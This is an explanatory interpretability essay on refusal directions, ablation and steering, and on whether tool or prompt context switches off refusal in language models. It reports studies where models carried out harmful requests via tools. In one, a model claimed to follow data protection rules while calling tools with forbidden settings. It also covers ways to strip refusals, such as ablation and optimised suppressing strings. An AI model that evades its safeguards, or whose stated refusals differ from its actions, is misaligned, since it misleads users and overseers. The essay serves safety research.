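# Can jailbreak resistance and instruction-following be localised to model components that context switches off?

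## What the question means and which parts of a model it concerns

Large language models are neural networks that write text. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, to keep refusing when a user tries to persuade them to comply, and otherwise to do what the prompt asks. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of these networks that produce each behaviour. In several models, they have found that a small set of parts can control refusal. This raises the question of whether the text around a request could turn those parts off while the rest of the model works normally.

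*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives an example of how this might look in a model's behaviour. In conversation, a model may decline to explain how to get at confidential patient records, but it may run the query when given a database tool. The paper also reports a model that wrote of its duty to follow data protection protocols while it called two tools with forbidden settings. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in conversation and 10% of them once it had a tool and an instruction to use it.

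The model's weights, the numbers set by training, were the same in both settings. Only the surrounding text differed, so the computation must have diverged somewhere. Rodríguez and colleagues name three places where it could have. The model might represent the harmfulness of the request differently. It might represent the harm well enough but fail to turn that into a refusal. Or it might reach the same internal state as in conversation but still call the tool before producing any refusal. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

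### How a transformer computes the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. For the vector $x$ at one token position,

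$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $\text{Attn}_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

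A refusal therefore begins as a high score for a particular token. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 of one model's refusals opened with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the scores for the first token were enough to tell whether the model would refuse or comply.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Searching for the parts responsible for a behaviour is practical because every part contributes by addition. A researcher can subtract one contribution, run the remaining layers, and see how the output changes.

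Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head separately determines how much to draw from each earlier position and what to copy from there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. One kind of head matches the second "Aunt" with the first, attends to the word that followed it, and copies "Sally" forward as a candidate for the next token. Earlier text can reach the position where the model begins its answer only through attention heads. Context can therefore switch a component on or off only through attention, even if that component is not itself an attention head.

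The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to a certain pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how well the pattern matches. Single neurons are hard to interpret because models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with directions and features. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the model represents something. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. It usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation from a few units chosen from a large set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are parts of the architecture,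 from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. "Component" can mean any of these, or a whole layer, as long as a researcher can intervene on it.

Some models also have experts, which are several smaller MLPs used side by side in place of a single one. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) explains that a router sends each token to a few of these experts. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the token "We" going to experts 1 and 3 and the token "love" going to experts 2 and 4. In such models, the text determines which parts run. That alone proves little about refusal, since most experts are inactive on any given token. In a model without experts, every head and neuron runs on every token, so "switched off" can only mean that a component's output has fallen close to zero or no longer affects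 the answer.

### What training puts where

Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant by training it on example answers or on comparisons between better and worse answers.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training. Where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts hardly changed, with maps of the locations correlating at 0.98 or higher between the two versions. But refusals of harmful test prompts rose from 21% in the base model to 98% in the finished assistant. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the assistant lowered its refusal rate only to 95%, which suggests that the two versions refuse by different means.

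The post-training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by written reasoning, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest causal effect on refusal was in one attention head after the first kind of training, in a late MLP layer after the second, and spread over several MLPs after the third. The third kind also used a different and smaller set of prompts, which may explain part of the difference. A location found in one released model may well not carry over to another, even if both descend from the same base.

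### Refusal, jailbreak resistance and instruction-following

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request instead of carrying it out. Refusals can be hard to count because a model may say it is declining and still do what was asked. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts every response in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then does it. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, instead count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a model that declined in words after it had already issued the tool call.

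Such choices can determine whether a result holds. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing a set of features from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT cut refusals of self-referential prompts from 100% to 35%, measured by counting refusal phrases. A second judge separated formal refusals from softer deflections. By its count, most of the lost refusals had become deflections, and the model disclosed little more than before.

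A model may refuse because a request is harmful, or because it lacks the knowledge or the tool it needs. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for harm and refusals for ignorance share a main direction but are not interchangeable inside the model. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of refusal may locate something other than the response to harm.

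Jailbreak resistance is the tendency to keep refusing a harmful request when someone has written the prompt to defeat refusal. A model can refuse nearly every plain request and still have little resistance to jailbreaks. Measured resistance also depends on the attacks in the test. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, adding written reasoning to the training of Llama-3.1-8B cut the success rate of one collection of attacks from 34% to 7%, but that of another only from 48% to 45%. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so attack success rates mean little without a count of wrongly refused harmless requests. The Llama model trained on example answers alone refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

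Instruction-following means producing output that meets the prompt's requirements, including its format, and resolving conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. OpenAI (2025) adds that the model should obey instructions within that order unless a request falls into a category that requires refusal or a safe partial answer.

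A refusal can follow one instruction while disobeying another. Suppose a bank instructs its assistant to discuss only banking, and a customer asks for a poem. The assistant obeys the developer and disobeys the user by refusing. This refusal has nothing to do with harm, and a component that controls it might be part of the machinery for ranking instructions. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) produces such refusals by instructing a model to withhold answers. The model never gave the answer, but a simple decoder could read it from the internal activations every time. Researchers who claim to have found "the refusal component" therefore need to specify which refusals it controls. A component that stops a model from refusing may also do so by weakening the model's obedience to the system prompt.

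### Five tests

The claim that context switches off a component behind one of these behaviours contains several smaller claims, and each needs its own experiment. Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it, so researchers intervene by changing the model's internal representations and checking how its output changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a harmless example in which the company's model Claude was completing a couplet and had represented the word "rabbit" internally as the coming rhyme. When the researchers subtracted that representation, the line ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

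A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour. When Du and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the Llama assistant, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 98% to 1%. Removing neurons by setting them to zero can push the network into states that it never enters in normal use, so Rodríguez and colleagues set them to their average value on harmless prompts instead.

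*Sufficiency* means that activating the component produces the behaviour. When Du and colleagues added the same direction on harmless prompts, the model went from refusing none of them to refusing all of them. Removing and adding a direction don't always give matching results. Gupta and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction from Mistral-7B lowered refusals of harmful requests from 49% to 33%, but adding it at its natural strength caused no refusals of harmless ones. In Qwen3-14B, adding the direction made the model refuse a third of harmless requests, while removing it raised refusals of harmful ones from 78% to 94%. Neither direction had passed a standard check that removing it barely changes predictions on harmless prompts, so poorly chosen directions may explain some of this mismatch.

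*Specificity* means that an intervention leaves other abilities intact and that random changes to the network do not have the same effect. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* provides good evidence of this. Removing one set of features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-referential prompts at 100%. Removing another set left refusals of harmful requests at 95% and cut refusals of self-referential prompts to 35%. Removing random features changed nothing. The model refused no ordinary requests in any condition, but refusal counts do not measure whether its answers were still good.

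*Generality* is the degree to which a result holds for new prompts. Du and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same two collections they had used to find the direction, so they did not test whether the result holds for disguised requests or other topics. A claim about jailbreak resistance needs to be tested on kinds of attack that were not used to find the component.

The fifth test is *context switching*. Ordinary changes in the surrounding text alone must turn the component's effect on or off, while the request and the weights stay the same. To test this, researchers run one request in two contexts and check whether the component's activity changes along with the behaviour. They then copy the activity from one run into the other (patching) to see whether this restores the behaviour.

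Success on the first four does not settle the fifth, because a component can control a behaviour without being what context switches off. Similarly, pulling a fuse may put out only the kitchen lights, and putting it back may restore them, in every house on the street. The kitchen could still have been dark last night because somebody used the wall switch.

The same mistake is possible with language models. An intervention can force a component into a state that no prompt would produce. When Gupta and colleagues added the refusal direction to the model Command R7B at its natural strength, half of the outputs were unusable text. Context can also change the behaviour through a different mechanism, leaving the component unchanged or changing it only as a side effect. In the same study, restoring the refusal signal that tools had weakened prevented only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four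 of five models.

A case from Anthropic's work on Claude comes closer to passing. By default, a circuit in the model makes it reply that it has too little information to answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities, which inhibit this circuit. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, doesn't inhibit it, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features by hand, Claude asserted that Batkin plays chess. Activating the features directly therefore has the same effect as a familiar name, and ordinary text can switch the circuit off. But changing the name also changes the request. For the patient records, the switch would have to work while the request stays the same.

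## Separating the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse

When a model runs the query on patient records, context may have switched off its recognition of the harm or only its decision to refuse. These are hard to tell apart with ordinary test prompts, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones. Any internal difference between the harmful and harmless sets could reflect recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

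### Four kinds of prompt

Researchers can separate the two by including the exceptions: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's average activation is a sum of vectors: $b$ for what all the prompts have in common, $h$ when the request is harmful, and $r$ when the model is about to refuse. With some invented examples, this gives:

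| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | How to build a bomb: $b + h + r$ | A scam email that the model agrees to write: $b + h$ |
| Harmless request | How to kill a frozen computer program: $b + r$ | How to bake a cake: $b$ |

Subtracting the model's activations on the cake request from its activations on the bomb request gives $h + r$, where $h$ is the recognition of harm and $r$ is the decision to refuse. Comparing harmful with harmless requests isolates $h$ if the model refused them all or answered them all. Comparing refused with answered requests isolates $r$ if all of them are harmful.

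With real prompts, the harmful requests that a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses, or worded differently, and $r$ then reflects those differences too. It may also be hard to find a clear $r$. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared 41 refused and 29 answered requests, all harmful and all in the same context. The resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.06 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction). But it ranked a refused request above an answered one only 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the harm direction and 50% for guessing. A classifier that used about 30 dimensions reached 84%, though such estimates tend to be too high with only 70 prompts. In that setting, the decision to refuse may not lie along any single direction.

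### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position they located a cluster of refused harmful requests and a cluster of answered harmless requests. Harmful requests that the model answered tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the answered cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused tended to lie closer to the harmless cluster at the first position and the refused cluster at the second. So the activations seem to sort by harm at the end of the instruction and by the coming response at the end of the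 prompt.

Zhao and colleagues then took a direction from each position. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't be used to tell their effects apart. The team instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

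The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, since a mere push towards refusing would have worked against it. The unchanged "No" about the cake is much weaker evidence. When the team added the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". The direction is unlikely to have made the model judge bombs harmless. It probably makes words like "No" more likely, in which case we can infer little about the model's judgement from its answer about the cake.

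The result has also been hard to repeat in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that a harm direction reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama. In a second test on Llama, which compared it with random directions of the same strength, the harm direction reversed none.

The separation itself has more support. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a harm direction and a refusal direction from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token at which they read the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones. The team found the same pattern in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model with the change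 in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal, and found a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer.

A high cosine can also mislead if the two contrasts use overlapping prompts. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.98 between the harm and refusal directions at the end of the instruction, but called the match close to tautological because much the same prompts had defined both. The cosine was 0.49 later, in the model's written reasoning. A reported cosine therefore means little without the layer, token position and prompts used to compute it.

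Harmfulness can also be detectable in a model's activations before the model computes most of its support for refusing. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tracked both in six Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. A simple classifier could detect harmfulness from the activations throughout the reasoning. The MLP layers added little support for refusing at any point sampled during the reasoning, but a large amount just before the first word of the answer. An experimenter who measured refusal only during the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the MLP layers' contribution to it was switched off.

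### Adding one without the other

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, produced the missing cells of the table artificially. They ran harmful and harmless prompts with the model intact, and again with the attention heads that matter most for refusal switched off. Their refusal vector approximates a difference of differences:

$$r \approx (\text{harmful}_{\text{on}} - \text{harmful}_{\text{off}}) - (\text{harmless}_{\text{on}} - \text{harmless}_{\text{off}}).$$

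The second bracket cancels whatever those heads add to every prompt. The harm vector comes from the two "off" conditions, where the model should recognise harm without preparing to refuse. This calculation depends on the assumption that the heads carry the refusal and none of the recognition.

Adding the refusal vector to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 0% to 96%, so the model can refuse even when a request is harmless. The same intervention raised refusals only to 42% in Mistral-7B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B. On a second set of harmless prompts, refusals reached 64% in Llama, 6% in Mistral and 28% in Qwen. Wu and colleagues call the vector a functional switch, which is a fair description for Llama but overstates the vector's effect in the other two models.

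They tested the harm vector on 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about silencing someone, which Llama normally took to be about a loud talker. With the vector added, Llama interpreted 42% of the prompts as harmful, but it refused fewer than a tenth of those and mostly answered the rest with darker text and a warning. Mistral and Qwen interpreted 74% and 96% of the prompts as harmful, and refused more than nine tenths of those. Half of the prompts asked for narratives, where a dark turn need not call for refusal, so Llama's result may partly reflect the kind of request. In Mistral and Qwen, recognising harm normally leads to refusal, as one would expect if recognition is an input to the decision to refuse, and this close connection is compatible with the two having separate representations.

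Models also differ in how far refusal can be removed without disturbing anything upstream. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B, the model's score on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Moral judgement is broader than recognising harm, but the result makes it risky to assume that an intervention on Llama's refusals leaves its assessment of the request unchanged.

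### Refusing for lack of knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared refusals for harm with refusals for ignorance, using 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and nearly the same wording. In a set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another for the phone number of a real private person, which it should not give. The other two prompts are slightly edited versions of these, one made answerable and the other benign. The researchers kept only the sets in which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two.

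This design holds topic and format constant well, but it mixes the reason for refusing with the refusal itself. In the notation above, the safety comparison gives $h + r$, and the knowledge comparison gives $k + r$, where $k$ stands for recognising that the answer is unavailable. At the layer where the two vectors agreed most, their cosines were between 0.70 and 0.79. If $h$, $k$ and $r$ were mutually perpendicular, and $h$ and $k$ equally long, a cosine of 0.75 would make $r$ about 1.7 times as long as either, so the reasons would still be a substantial part of each vector.

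The overlap is uneven. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also sorted the knowledge prompts with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, not far above chance.

The two kinds of refusal differed most in the final layers. There, the shared direction favoured words like "sorry" over "sure", while the difference between the two kinds separated words like "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Adding the part specific to one kind changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. The study describes this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reasons later. That order is plausible, although the classifiers could already detect the uneven overlap in early layers.

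### How wording gets into a direction

Comparing correctly labelled harmful and harmless prompts can still pick out something other than harm, because the prompts may also differ in length, source and final punctuation. The punctuation matters a great deal if the researcher reads activations at the last token of the instruction.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on phrasing. The main experiment concerned a different concept, whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël wrote 36 combinations of framings for "this is a test" and "this is ordinary use" and placed the same tasks inside each. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while the average across different wordings was 0.37. Reusing one phrasing on many more examples therefore makes a direction look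 very reliable without making it less dependent on that phrasing.

Noël also examined a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to find refusal directions. A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. Ranking by prompt length alone did so about 80% of the time. A direction that separates such prompts almost perfectly may therefore reflect differences in vocabulary.

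Closely matched prompts are the best protection against mistaking surface features for harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used pairs on which a classifier of surface features scored 0.54, close to the 0.5 of guessing. A classifier that read the internal state of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, still scored 0.95, so that model represents something about harm beyond the prompt's surface features. Tests of context switching need the same precaution, because if a tool description adds new words near the request, a harm direction may respond to those words.

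### When the two appear in training

Harm directions can reflect the wording of prompts rather than their harmfulness, which is easiest to see in an untrained model. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, built harm directions at 39 stages of the training of Olmo 3 7B. The directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts very well from the start, when the weights were still random. A random network has learned nothing about harm, but different words already produce different activations. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in other vocabulary, some early scores dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. They came close to chance only when the harmless prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones.

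Steering gave a more believable date of about step 100,000 of pretraining. Directions from the earliest stages made the finished model incoherent or had no reliable effect, while those from about that step onwards began to change its refusals predictably. Directions from after post-training worked much better. The largest single rotation in the directions came when the developers first trained the model on example answers. Some of that rotation may come from refusal entering the measurement. A trained assistant refuses many of the harmful prompts, so the comparison yields $h + r$ where it used to yield mostly $h$.

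Adding the finished directions could raise refusals from 31% to nearly 100%, but subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace infer that harm is just one cause of refusal.

The refusal direction seems to be newer than the recognition of harm. Reblitz-Richardson built one refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-3-7B and another in the finished assistant, and found a cosine of 0.155 between them, about twice what a matched random comparison would give. The cosine did not grow over the last part of pretraining. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that removing a base model's refusal direction barely affects the assistant. Weng and colleagues also found that recognition and refusal changed differently in 18 pairs of base and finished models. Harmfulness was no easier to read after post-training, while the MLPs' contribution to refusing harmful requests rose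 in every pair. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, could read harmful intent in 12 models, including base models and versions that had lost their refusals, with an average score of 0.98. Word counts alone can also score well, so this result is not strong evidence of understanding unless it holds on matched prompts.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

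Comparing refused with answered requests requires sorting the responses. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy and repeatable, but it is especially risky in steering experiments, because a vector that only makes apologetic words more likely will look like one that makes the model decline. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers accepted that their refusal direction may work in this shallower way, by eliciting refusal words directly.

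A second language model can judge the whole response instead, and can label incoherent text separately, but its mistakes may not be random. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against two people who had each labelled 1,200 responses. The two people agreed only moderately, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers measured how much more alike two models' failures are when the models share a pretraining run, and found a difference of 0.20 using the judge's labels and 0.16 using the human labels. A judge may repeat the same error on two nearly identical responses, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

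Forcing a model to choose between two words removes the need to interpret its answers, but it also excludes most of the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader noticed that "refusal rate" measured how often the model used refusal phrases in one of the team's charts and how often it answered "No" in another. The researcher confirmed this and added that, without the forced choice, a steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer. The two-word format would have recorded these refusals as judgements about harm.

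Weng and colleagues avoid generated text altogether. They convert the residual stream at any layer into token scores $z$, as if it were the last layer, and compute

$$\text{RES} = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t},$$

where $R$ is a list of words typical of refusals and $C$ a list typical of compliance. To check that a layer favours refusal and isn't simply writing more strongly in general, they repeated the calculation with 16 other word lists. Before post-training, the MLPs' push towards refusal words was 1.1 times their typical push towards the control words, and afterwards 4.2 times. The score can follow a decision layer by layer, which no reading of the final text can do, but it depends on the model expressing refusal in the listed words. When Wu and colleagues translated Qwen2.5's refusal vector into vocabulary, they got mostly fragments of computer code.

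With tools, the outcome to record is whether the call went out, whatever the model wrote.

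## Finding and testing a refusal direction

Subtracting one average activation from another, as in the table of four kinds of prompt, is also the usual way to find a refusal direction. Let $H$ be a set of harmful prompts, $S$ a set of harmless ones, and $x(p)$ the activation for prompt $p$ at one layer and one token position. The difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p), \qquad r = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

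Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction $r$ of length 1. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and their average was (4, 5) for the harmful prompts and (1, 1) for the harmless ones. The difference $v$ would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so $r$ would be (0.6, 0.8). In Gemma-2-9B-IT, $v$ and $r$ have 3,584 dimensions.

As with the bomb and cake requests, this direction mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula to compare prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, so the resulting direction should more closely reflect the decision to refuse.

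The formula gives a different vector for every layer and token position, so researchers compute many candidates and keep the one that works best on a separate set of validation prompts. That direction will look good on the validation prompts because they were used to choose it, so it has to be tested on others.

### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along $r$. Addition pushes the activation along $r$ by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

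$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (r \cdot x)\,r, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha r.$$

If $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation is $x = (5, 2)$, the projection $r \cdot x$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.6$. Ablation subtracts $4.6r = (2.76, 3.68)$ from $x$ and leaves $(2.24, -1.68)$. The projection on $r$ is now zero, and the component perpendicular to $r$ is unchanged. Adding $3r$ to $x$ instead ($\alpha = 3$) gives $(6.8, 4.4)$, with a projection of 7.6.

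Ablation removes a different amount from each activation, while steering with a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the same amount from all of them. Subtracting $4.6r$ has the same effect as ablation on (5, 2). But the activation (1, 0.5) has a projection of only 1, so the same subtraction would take it to −3.6, a value the model may never produce by itself. Arditi, whose team's work on refusal directions is the starting point for most later studies, suggested in an online discussion that this matters more for some concepts than for others. Sentiment runs from very bad to very good, so a negative push has a natural meaning. Refusal seems to be either on or off, so setting it to zero makes more sense than pushing it below zero. He offered this as a rough mental model and wasn't sure it was right.

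Ablation also changes the activations of harmless requests, because their usual projection onto $r$ isn't zero. In the example, the harmless prompts averaged (1, 1), which has a projection of 1.4, and ablation reduces that to zero. Some damage to ordinary answers would therefore be unsurprising, even if $r$ were exactly the right direction.

Researchers usually ablate a direction at every layer, because later layers could write it back if it were ablated at only one. They usually add it at just one layer. Ablation therefore tests whether the model can still refuse when no part of it can use the direction, while addition tests whether the direction can cause a refusal when added at one layer.

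### The single-direction result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied both interventions to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested necessity on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and sufficiency on harmless instructions from Alpaca. In each model they found one direction whose ablation largely stopped refusals of harmful instructions, and whose addition made the model refuse harmless ones. They checked the responses for refusal phrases and also scored their safety, which showed that ablation had led to unsafe answers and hadn't merely removed the refusal phrases.

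In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used the same method on three later models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse 97% to 100% of 100 harmless instructions. Subtracting it made them answer 80% to 85% of 100 harmful ones. So the effect is easy to reproduce, at least in small open models and on plainly worded requests.

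Arditi and colleagues also found that ablating the direction had little effect on standard benchmarks except TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points across seven models. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer often has to reject what the question assumes, and the direction may carry some of the model's reluctance to accept such assumptions. A specificity test that used only school-style exam questions would not have detected the loss.

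### Concept cones

These experiments show that one direction works, but they don't rule out others. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by optimising a random vector so that adding it produced refusals, ablating it removed them, and ablating it on harmless prompts changed the output as little as possible. The last condition seems to have helped, since TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.1 points with the new directions instead of 5.6.

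They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A concept cone is the set of all vectors

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. The coefficients can't be negative because a vector that points away from refusal would undo the effect. The team drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. It found cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the larger cones, however, the weakest directions removed far fewer refusals, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit levelled off at four dimensions.

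A single true refusal direction is hard to reconcile with the five-dimensional cones. Ablating a vector close to the true direction would have part of the same effect, but five perpendicular vectors cannot all be close to it. If they share it equally, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with it, and ablating any one of them leaves 80% of the true component in place. A single direction would therefore explain the cones only if losing a fifth of its strength were often enough to prevent a refusal, which is possible for a model close to its refusal threshold but is a demanding assumption.

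Ablating one direction can weaken another that is perpendicular to it, because ablation changes the input to the next layer, which can then write less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that was perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer.

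Even under this standard, they found several directions that controlled refusal better than random vectors did, though each was weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together removed more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. This is the best evidence in the study that the directions affect different processes, since ablating several copies of one signal should not have this added effect.

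The case is weaker because Wollschläger and colleagues produced the example responses for the optimisation by intervening on the models with the difference-in-means direction. All the new directions were therefore optimised to reproduce the same kinds of refusal and compliance, and the team acknowledges that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find a vector that controls the output but that the model does not normally use. To investigate this, the team optimised strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings suppressed it and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but strings built for the purpose are weak evidence of what an ordinary system prompt or tool description would do.

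### Different reasons for refusing

The cones concern refusals of harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether one direction also covers refusals for other reasons. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer. Ten of the categories shared one pool of harmless comparison prompts, so differences between those ten directions had to come from the prompts that called for refusal.

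In Gemma-2-9B-IT, most pairs of refusal directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. By this measure, refusal corresponds to several related directions rather than a single one. The directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

The steering results were more uniform. The team tested each direction on 200 prompts, 100 that Gemma should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They chose the prompts so that Gemma refused exactly half of each group without steering. At the reported strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the first group and at least 93% of the second, and none made it better at telling the groups apart.

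That comparison is less informative than it sounds, because any two interventions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. Results below that ceiling are more useful. In Llama-3-8B, the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals only to 65% in the first group and 70% in the second, so the two rates still rose together. In the Qwen model, the same direction barely changed either rate. The categories unrelated to safety also generally approached the ceiling somewhat more slowly. Joad and colleagues describe all 11 directions as one control knob, which fits the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal well, provided that some directions can be less effective than others.

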